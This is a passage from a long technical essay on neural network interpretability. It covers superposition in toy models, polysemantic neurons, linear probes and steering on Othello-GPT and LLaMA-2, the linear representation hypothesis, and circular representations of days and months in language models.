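When one feature is active, only that feature appears in the output, but with a strength of 0.691 instead of 1. When two neighbouring features are active, the network reproduces both exactly. The output is badly wrong when features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, are both active. Their vectors add up to a short vector along direction 2, so the output contains feature 2, which is inactive, and neither of the active features.

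This mistake is rare enough to be worth accepting. If each feature is active 5% of the time, a pair like 1 and 3 is active with no others on about 1% of inputs. A network that stored only two features at right angles would lose at least one of the other three on about 14% of inputs. But if each feature were active half the time, about 80% of inputs would contain two or more features, and the pentagon would often produce errors.

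The reading of 0.691 is easier to fix than the collision. Making each vector about 1.20 long and setting the bias to $-0.447$ brings the reading for a single full-strength feature back to 1, and trained networks do lengthen their vectors to compensate for the bias. Weak features still read too low, and a lone feature at strength 0.3 would disappear. Trained networks use only a slight negative bias, presumably because a larger one would wipe out too many weak features.

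Interference also makes the network easier to attack. Small changes to several other features can add up to a large error in an important one. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Larger networks and correlated features

Elhage and colleagues went on to train networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each stored feature takes up. For feature $i$ this is

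$$D_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

with the sum running over all the features, including feature $i$ itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores ½. Many features clustered at fractions that match simple shapes, such as ¾ for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), ⅔ for a triangle and ⅖ for a pentagon. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel one another. Elhage and colleagues thought this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it is at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

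We can probably learn more about real networks from their experiments with correlated features. If several features often occur together, the network places them at right angles when it has room. With less room, it puts them close together, which does little harm, as we saw with neighbouring features in the pentagon. With still less room, it merges them and stores only their combination. Features that never occur together share space most readily, often as opposites, which fits the 2020 explanation of why cars and dogs would share neurons.

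The toy model would also lead us to expect the merged curve detector that Cammarata found in his ten-neuron layer, since curves at nearby angles excite many of the same detectors. But it makes retraining a network several times a weaker test for superposition, because correlations in the data influence which features share a neuron, and the same unrelated features could end up together in every run.

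### Many nearly orthogonal directions

Five features stored in two dimensions overlap a lot. High-dimensional spaces can store far more features with little overlap. Only $m$ directions can be exactly at right angles to each other in $m$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $m$.

One way to see this is to pick directions at random. The overlap between two random unit vectors averages zero and is typically about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. The probability that it exceeds some tolerance $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. A set of $N$ vectors contains about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is below

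$$N^2 e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$$

This is less than one when $N$ is below $e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$, so at least one set of that size has no bad pair. With 4,096 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions squares that number, to nearly 800 million.

Small overlaps can still add up. If $k$ other features are active at full strength and their overlaps have random signs, the total interference on one reading is about $\sqrt{k/m}$. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features, that is about 0.16, which a network can filter out. If all 28,000 features were active, it would be about 2.6, and the signal of 1 would be lost.

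How many features fit also depends on how the network reads them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, compares decoders. A single linear map that can recover every combination of $k$ active features needs a width nearly proportional to $k^2$, while a method that searches for the sparsest explanation of a vector can work with a width roughly proportional to $k$. A network layer applies one linear map and one nonlinearity and does not run a search, so capacity estimates based on search methods may be too high for real networks.

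### Computing with features that share neurons

So far the network has only had to store features and return them unchanged. Its compressed vector $h$ has no nonlinearity, so it is a reasonable model of a transformer's residual stream but a poor one of the transformer's MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. Some of its neurons represented a single feature and others several, and the proportion representing several grew as the features became sparser. But the task still didn't require a hidden ReLU, and the trained network bypassed the nonlinearity where possible.

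A better test requires the neurons to compute something. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of a number, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of many sparse inputs and found that these circuits, too, could share neurons. They suggested that a real network might be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

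Computing with shared neurons is harder than storing features in them, however. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, worked out how many small circuits fit into one network if only $z$ of them are active on any input. For circuits that are $d$ neurons wide and a network with $D$ neurons per layer, the limit is about

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic terms. Doubling the width of the network therefore roughly quadruples the number of circuits it can run, whereas it roughly squares the number of features it can merely store.

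The difference arises because an inactive circuit's weights are still in the network, while an inactive feature adds nothing to the activation vector. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones, which send them back as noise in the next layer. To stop the noise from growing, each circuit has to ignore small inputs while it is inactive. The largest errors appear only from the second layer onwards, and Linsefors and Bushnaq found that an earlier version of the construction had got them wrong. The absolute-value network has a single hidden layer, so its success doesn't show that a deep network could keep the noise from growing.

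Each circuit in their construction also uses only a small fraction of the network's neurons, and Linsefors expects this of almost any scheme that works over several layers. By contrast, *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a shallow toy network that learned to compute the logical AND of every pair of its inputs. Its solution was dense, with every neuron contributing to every output. The two results are compatible because the shallow network does not have to control noise over many layers.

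### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

The toy models show that superposition can make neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes, although researchers have sometimes treated them as a sign of superposition.

Rotation is the simplest cause of polysemantic neurons. If two neurons represent two features along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the feature directions overlap and a decoder can still recover the features, rather than by counting polysemantic neurons.

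Chance can also put two features on the same neuron. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found polysemantic neurons even in networks with enough neurons for every feature. As *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) summarises their result, the random weights at the start of training can place a neuron near several concepts at once. For a rough estimate of how often this could happen, suppose each feature settles on the neuron that responded to it most at the start. 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 neurons each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about five such pairs even though at least 900 neurons are unused.

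Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives examples from small language models trained to use very few neurons at a time. One neuron in a one-layer model responded to three unrelated things, including the "s" in "it's" and the "of" in "many of", and no other neuron fired to show which one was present. The model could still distinguish them by combining the neuron's activation with other information in the residual stream.

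When the researchers removed that other information, a different neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". The strength of the firing determined whether the model predicted a word such as "was" or the ending "acy". One direction therefore represents two concepts, distinguished only by the size of the activation, which contradicts the premise that each feature has its own direction. However, Anthropic got this result by changing the architecture in a way that severely limited the model's performance.

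*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that some neurons may look polysemantic only because the inputs that activate them share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may be detecting the word rather than two separate concepts.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* uses a particularly loose measure. It treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active neurons for more than one class of text, and reports an overlap of more than 60% between positive and negative IMDB film reviews in GPT-2. But any neuron that responds to talk about films could be among the most active for both.

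So even if the 2020 description of the cat-and-car neuron is right, that neuron alone would not show that InceptionV1 had more features than dimensions.

### Superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, goes further and proposes that a transformer's residual stream uses something like superposition but its MLP neurons do not. The claim is about well-trained networks near full capacity, because a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

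The main argument for the difference is that the neurons of every layer have to share the stream's dimensions, which puts the stream under much more pressure. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain how this bottleneck would affect circuits even if researchers had a perfect list of the model's features. Every connection between layers would have to pass through the stream's few dimensions, so two features that are never active together could appear to have a strong connection. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many such connections went unused across millions of tokens. Interference would produce this pattern, but the researchers had no further evidence that it was the cause, so they trained a one-layer transformer in which they could examine individual connections.

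Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The calculations in *Circuits in Superposition 2* support the claim about noise, since noise from shared neurons builds up over layers. They don't settle whether correcting it would take too many resources, because the paper also describes a way to keep the noise under control.

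Some evidence suggests that language models do correct errors. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tests the prediction that a network computing in superposition should suppress small random disturbances but stay sensitive to disturbances along its feature directions. The researchers nudged activation vectors in the residual stream and found that small nudges had little effect, but that the model was less robust to nudges along candidate feature directions. This matches the prediction, but I don't think it's enough to refute Linsefors, because any network should be more sensitive to directions it uses than to directions it ignores, whether or not its neurons share features.

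Linsefors's remaining reason is that VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into simple components, found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs were running more separate computations than they have neurons, VPD should have found more components than neurons. Linsefors developed VPD with Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The count could be too low, because VPD could miss rare components or combine several into one.

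Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password cracker called John the Ripper and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" both times. A neuron always writes along one fixed line in the stream, so if it served two unrelated features, we would expect it to add something for both whenever it fired. The low figure therefore also supports Linsefors, though a weak second contribution would be easy to miss.

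The most obvious objection, which Linsefors also raises, is that language models store more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an MLP can store that many. Garcia, Liu and colleagues calculate the MLP's weights, instead of training them, by treating it as a Hebbian memory. Such a network stores an association by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. Storing $F$ facts this way takes on the order of $F \log F$ parameters, which is the best rate information theory allows, and earlier studies found that language models store facts at close to that rate.

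The number of facts an MLP can store is limited by its number of weights. It has thousands of weights for each neuron, so it can store many more facts than it has neurons if each neuron contributes to many facts. Whether this counts as superposition depends on what the features are. If each fact is a feature, the neurons are in superposition. But if the features are things like "France" and "capital city", and a fact is a link between them, a model could store millions of facts with far fewer features.

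## A model trained on Othello moves, and the claim that concepts are directions

The toy models of 2022 stored every feature along a direction because Elhage and colleagues built them that way. With $h = Wx$, no other format was possible. Researchers had expected real networks to use directions since 2013, when Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues examined the word vectors in a recurrent network, an older type of language model that processes a text one word at a time. The vectors for "king" and "queen" differed in roughly the same way as those for "man" and "woman", so that

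$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

The same step seemed to lead from the male word to the female word in every such pair, even though nobody had labelled any word by gender.

To check how regular word vectors are, researchers pose analogy questions ("man is to king as woman is to what?"), do the arithmetic, and pick the word whose vector is closest in angle to the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GloVe word vectors got 75% of the answers right on analogy tests but less than 30% on a larger benchmark. The original scoring method also raised scores by excluding the words in the question from the possible answers. If the step from "man" to "woman" is short, the result stays close to "king", and once "king" is excluded, "queen" may be the nearest word even if the step is only roughly right.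 In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) kept the question's items among the possible answers, and analogies between number sequences still came out right 99.2% of the time in small networks trained to copy or reverse such sequences.

### Reading a board from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether a model that predicts sequences merely memorises statistics or also represents what produces the sequences. They used the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs and flip them to the player's own colour.

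Their model, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its input is a list of moves such as C5 or D6, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or any information about the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

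They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than their 27% error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden ReLU layer had an error of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They repeated this at each layer from the fourth onwards, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12, and even on boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model therefore used its representation of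 the board, but Li and colleagues concluded that this representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained model with different labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the current player and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

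| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be $+1$ for my disc and $-1$ for yours, and let $t$ be $+1$ when the current player is black and $-1$ when the current player is white. The disc's colour, with black as $+1$, is then

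$$c = m\,t$$

If the model stores $m$ and $t$ along two directions, no weighted sum of them equals their product. When all four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are equally common, a linear probe fitted by logistic regression does no better than guessing the colour. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that classified all of those correctly and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

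The new labels suit the game better than the old ones because a transformer applies the same weights at every turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's. Some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

Linear directions make editing the board much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer:

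$$x' = x + \alpha\,p_{\text{mine}}$$

This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the gradient-based edit, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc left 0.02. The researchers also found directions for whether the latest move had flipped a disc, which they had not expected the model to represent. Subtracting such a direction cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

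Li and colleagues' measurements were sound, and they correctly concluded that the model used a representation of the board. But the failure of linear probes to read the colour of the discs did not show that the representation was nonlinear.

### How the choice of variables affects the test

Othello-GPT shows that whether a representation looks linear can depend on which features one looks for. Nanda and colleagues give another example, a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose activation is the square of their distance. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but Newton's law uses the squared distance, so the square may be the more natural variable for the network to represent.

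The claim that concepts are directions can't be refuted if researchers may respond to every failed linear probe by choosing new variables. For example, the hidden units of the nonlinear Othello probe are variables from which a linear map can read the disc's colour, so the board was already "linear" in that sense. The "mine" and "yours" labels are a better defence of the claim because they are simple and follow from the rules of the game. They also led to a new, falsifiable prediction that adding one vector would change which moves the model predicts to be legal.

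Word order raises a similar problem. If a network represents the sequence 2, 1, 7 as the sum of one vector for each number, it cannot distinguish it from 2, 7, 1. Treating "2 in first place" as a concept of its own solves this, but the number of concepts becomes enormous. Zhang and McCoy propose a more systematic format, in which the network multiplies a vector $f_i$ for the content by a vector $r_i$ for its position and adds up the results:

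$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the outer product, the table of products of each entry of $f_i$ with each entry of $r_i$. A linear probe can still recover the content at any position as long as the position vectors are linearly independent. Zhang and McCoy fitted this format, followed by a linear map, to models' vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It accounted for more than 90% of the variance in models built to represent sentences and more than 60% in ordinary language models. The sentences all followed one template, so longer and less regular text would be a harder test.

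The weak form of the hypothesis, that many concepts are directions, is especially hard to refute because its supporters can say that a counterexample is not one of those concepts. The strong form, read literally, says that every concept is a direction, and concepts that form circles have already refuted that. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the strong form as covering "all or the vast majority" of features, and a few circles would not refute that version.

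Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with specific claims. A researcher would name the model, the layer, the feature $y$, the set of inputs $D$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance, and then check whether some linear map reads the feature accurately enough:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(W h(x) + b,\; y(x))\big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error. With a tolerance of 1% at the best layer of Othello-GPT, the claim is true for "mine" and "yours" and false for black and white. But a claim this precise covers only one feature in one model, so it gives little support for using linear tools on another feature. The survey counts 447 papers from 2025 that use the term "linear representation hypothesis", up from 11 in 2023, and a substantial fraction rely on the hypothesis to justify such tools.

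### Measuring a concept and changing it

Calling a concept "linear" can mean that pairs of words that differ in that concept differ by the same vector, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector changes it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) explains how these meanings are related at a model's output.

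A language model turns a context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$ and has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$ that could come next. The probability of each word is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". The concept has a linear representation if $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$, $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, and all other such differences point in the same direction $\bar\gamma_W$.

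The connection to probing follows in one step. The log-odds of two words depend only on the difference between their vectors, so

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda(x)^\top \bar\gamma_W$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair. Projecting the context vector onto the concept's direction therefore measures how far the model favours the female word.

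Changing a concept may need a different vector from the one that measures it. Suppose, in two dimensions, that $(1, 0)$ measures male to female and $(1, 1)$ measures English to French. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the context vector raises the log-odds of female words by 1, but it also raises those of French words by 1, because $(1,0)\cdot(1,1) = 1$. Adding $(1, -1)$ changes only gender, because it raises the log-odds of female words by 1 and leaves those of French words unchanged.

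An inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that also determines which ones are at right angles, links the two vectors. The ordinary dot product has no special status here. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all the probabilities the same but generally changes the angles between concepts. Since training depends only on the probabilities, it doesn't determine those angles. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary:

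$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v, \qquad \bar\lambda_W = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_W$$

The second formula converts the measuring vector $\bar\gamma_W$ into the steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$. In the two-dimensional example, with a covariance of $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, the formula turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,-1)$, as required.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, word pairs lined up with a direction computed from the other pairs much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The researchers computed these directions from single words, but the French-to-Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text. The male-to-female direction did not. In one example, the model's most likely continuation of "Long live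 the" was "king". As the researchers added more of the male-to-female steering vector, "queen" became the most likely continuation and "king" fell out of the top five.

They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles under the new inner product. Lee and colleagues point out that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too, so this is weaker evidence than the steering. The same objection applies to some results in Park and colleagues' *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. That paper extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests it on more than 900 concepts.

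Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A probe and a steering vector are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they change in different ways when the coordinates change, so using one as the other requires an inner product to convert it. Nanda and colleagues successfully steered with their Othello probe's vectors without this conversion, but the mathematics does not guarantee that doing so will work in another model.

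### Why training might produce directions

Park and colleagues' definition does not explain why a network would represent concepts as directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that directions are easy for the next layer to read, but this does not guarantee that training will produce them.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument that training favours directions. Their model treats each word as a combination of binary concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. Some contexts settle a concept, so the model has to make words with the wrong value very unlikely. Let $w_1$ be the vector for a context in which the concept is present, $w_0$ the vector for one in which it is absent, and $v_c$ the difference between the vectors of two words that differ only in this concept. The relevant part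 of the loss is

$$L = \sum_c \Big[\exp(-v_c^\top w_1) + \exp(v_c^\top w_0)\Big]$$

Every pair of words has the same two terms, so with the context vectors fixed, gradient descent moves each $v_c$ by a combination of the same two vectors, $w_1$ and $-w_0$. The loss never reaches zero, so the differences keep growing and their random starting points matter less and less. In the limit, the differences all point in the same direction, which is the regularity behind "king" and "queen".

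The proof covers a much simpler system than a language model. The system trains on this part of the problem alone, and each context and each word has its own freely adjustable vector, with no layers between them. Every combination of concepts must have its own word, so fifteen binary concepts would need 32,768 words, about the size of LLaMA-2's vocabulary. A further theorem covers the case where the context vectors train too, but it requires all the vectors to start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths.

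Simulations suggest that some of these conditions are not essential. When Jiang and colleagues trained on three to seven concepts without the special starting point, the differences for each concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Linearity also held when they left out some of the contexts and combinations. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence was closer in direction to related word pairs than to unrelated ones, though the match was much weaker than in the simulations.

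Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture itself makes linear structure necessary. A transformer uses a linear map to compute its output scores, and its attention heads use linear maps to move information between positions. Under their theorem, any "communicable" feature must occupy the same subspace in every context. But they define a communicable feature as one that a linear map can decode. If $w^\top h$ gives the feature's value, then everything the map reads lies along $w$, whatever the rest of the network does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the features a network uses are ones that a linear map can read. The paper also doesn't establish when the subspace is a single direction.

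Saurez and colleagues' experiment is more informative than their theorem. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 but replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some runs the linear probe also succeeded, so linear structure can form with a nonlinear output layer but isn't necessary. They take this as support for their theory, but it also shows the theory's limit. Every layer of an ordinary transformer contains an MLP, so information that only an MLP will use doesn't have to be represented linearly.

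The mathematical arguments also fit the experiments poorly, and nobody has yet explained why. The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues cover only the vectors just before the output. But as Lee and colleagues note, experiments find the clearest linear representations in the middle of a network. In one study of properties such as truthfulness and refusal, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

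Whether a relation is linear also seems to depend on the training data. According to the same survey, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a linear map from a model's representation of a country to that of its capital, but none from companies to their chief executives, although earlier work had shown that models learned both relations well. Relations were linear when their terms often appeared together in the training data. If this frequency is the cause, which nobody has established, linearity would be common for familiar concepts and unreliable for rare ones.

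### Truth directions and the Jacobian lens

A linear probe can read many concepts in large language models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about these models, describes a "truth direction" that Marks and Tegmark identified in 2023 using a linear probe that distinguished true statements from false ones across topics and datasets. Other researchers probed a model at several points during training and found that concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text.

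If a probe succeeds across topics, it hasn't merely learned facts about one subject. But it could still be detecting how familiar or plausible a claim is rather than whether it is true, because true statements are usually also statements that people often write. Testing the probe on false claims that many people believe would help to separate these possibilities. Even if the probe passed, a further experiment would have to show that changing the direction changes the model's output.

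The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is derived from the model's own computation and needs no labelled examples. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in one vector change another. The lens uses Jacobians to measure how a middle layer's activations affect later computation, and averages these Jacobians over many token positions. This gives one matrix per layer, which converts an activation vector into a list of tokens for the concepts the vector represents.

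Any smooth function is approximately linear for small enough changes, so the existence of a Jacobian is not evidence of how a model represents concepts. But the lens works with a Jacobian averaged across contexts, which is some evidence that directions keep their meaning from one context to another. If the model encoded a concept in a different direction in every context, averaging would blur the concept.

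But the average is noisy because some positions have very irregular gradients. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights. The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The final lens is still one linear map per layer, and it found the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. It may work better because the discarded clusters contain only noise, or because they are places where the model uses another format. The lens expresses its readings as tokens, so it would be a poor way to find a concept that has no word.

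### Why a successful probe does not show use

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers trained probes to read syntax, semantic roles and sentence length from network activations, producing what Barez and colleagues call "a rich catalogue of information". The networks may not have used all of it. Suppose a layer stores a verb's tense twice, in its first and second coordinates, and the next layer uses only the first. A probe on the second coordinate would be perfectly accurate, but changing that coordinate would not change the model's output.

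A probe can also pick up a concept other than the one it was trained to detect. Park and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the French texts are mostly about men. A probe trained on it to detect gender would use the language of the text as a clue, so its direction would mix the two concepts. Adding that direction might change the language as well as the gender.

The nonlinear Othello probe could compute a disc's colour from whose turn it was and whether the disc belonged to the player about to move, so its high accuracy was no evidence that the model represented colour. The intervention by Li and colleagues still succeeded because changing the activations until the probe's output changed to another colour also changed the information about whether the disc belonged to that player.

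The model also relies on the board more at some points in a game than at others. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly and the earliest layer at which the model's legal moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly often towards the end. In those positions, the model could not have derived the moves from the complete board, which the probes found only at a later layer. It may have used a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. But editing the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The researchers suggest that the model has several circuits for predicting moves and that the one using the board remains active alongside a simpler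 one.

Interventions can also miss a representation that the model uses. Nanda and colleagues had to add their vectors at several layers before Othello-GPT changed its predictions. In an example from Li and colleagues, the model reversed an edit to a disc at the next layer, and stopped reversing it only after further edits at later layers. Researchers who edited only one layer could have concluded that the model did not use its representation of the board.

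## Days of the week in a circle: features that are not single directions

Many concepts that researchers have steered with a single vector have two values, such as whether a disc is mine or yours, or whether a word is male or female. A direction suits such concepts because moving one way along it gives one value and moving the other way gives the other. But the week has seven days, and Sunday leads back to Monday, so no straight line can put every day next to both of its neighbours.

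Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and argued that the circle is one feature with two dimensions (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

### When two dimensions make one feature

Anyone can plot two unrelated features on a plane, so the claim needs a rule for when two dimensions belong together. Engels and colleagues define a $d$-dimensional feature as a function that gives $d$ numbers for every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits those numbers into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet one of two conditions:

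- **The parts are independent**, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of places are an example.
- **The parts form a mixture**, in which they are not active at the same time. An example is "breed of dog" with a separate axis for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in this way. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. For example, if the horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, the vertical one must be zero.

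Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores to measure how close they come. The first is the amount of information the parts share under the rotation that makes this amount smallest. The second is the largest fraction of the points that fits in a thin band around a straight line.

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary entries could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active at once, which the training penalises. The dictionary is therefore likely to learn many entries that point to different parts of the circle. They grouped entries that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the results.

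In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. They ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combination of the two scores. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

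### Three days after Saturday

On a circle, adding days is a rotation. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day $\alpha$ sits at

$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha) = \big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

so each day is about 51.4 degrees further round than the one before. Saturday is at 257.1 degrees. Adding three days means turning by another 154.3 degrees, which gives 411.4. A full turn is 360 degrees, so this is the same point as 51.4 degrees, which is Tuesday. The circle takes care of the new week without any extra step.

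Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, no better than guessing. It also has circles for the days and months, so a model can evidently have such circles without being able to calculate with them.

To test whether the two larger models use their circles, the researchers trained a linear probe that maps the activations for the day's token onto the circle. They then moved the activation from one day's point to another's, for example from Monday's to Friday's, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer to "Two days from Monday" should change from Wednesday to Sunday. In early layers, this edit changed the answers almost as much as replacing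 the whole activation. For points inside and outside the circle, the angle determined the day. Phrases such as "very early on Monday" landed on the Sunday side of Monday, as expected if the circle represents time continuously.

The edit shows that the model reads the day from the circle, but not that it adds by rotating around it, because a model that converted the day into an ordinary number before adding would respond the same way. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) that Llama-3.1-8B does make this kind of conversion. For "six months after August", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, then maps 14 to February.

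The evidence comes from patching between different kinds of question. At layer 18, Feucht and colleagues located the part of the activation that holds the result and copied it from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt. Across such patches, the model gave the predicted sum (here 14, or sometimes 114) in over 60% of cases, and it never gave a month. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer February. When the model got a month question wrong, patching often showed that it had computed the correct sum (30 for "twenty months after October") and failed only in converting it to a month.

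In that layer's MLP, 28 neurons (0.2% of the total) do most of the addition. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other MLP neurons cut it only to 86%. These 28 neurons also write to circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, instead of 7 or 12. For instance, 4 and 14 are at the same point on the circle with period 10, but at different points on circles with longer periods.

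*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that training a model further on month questions sharpened its circles with decimal periods but not the others. No circle with period 12 emerged, although one might expect it to.

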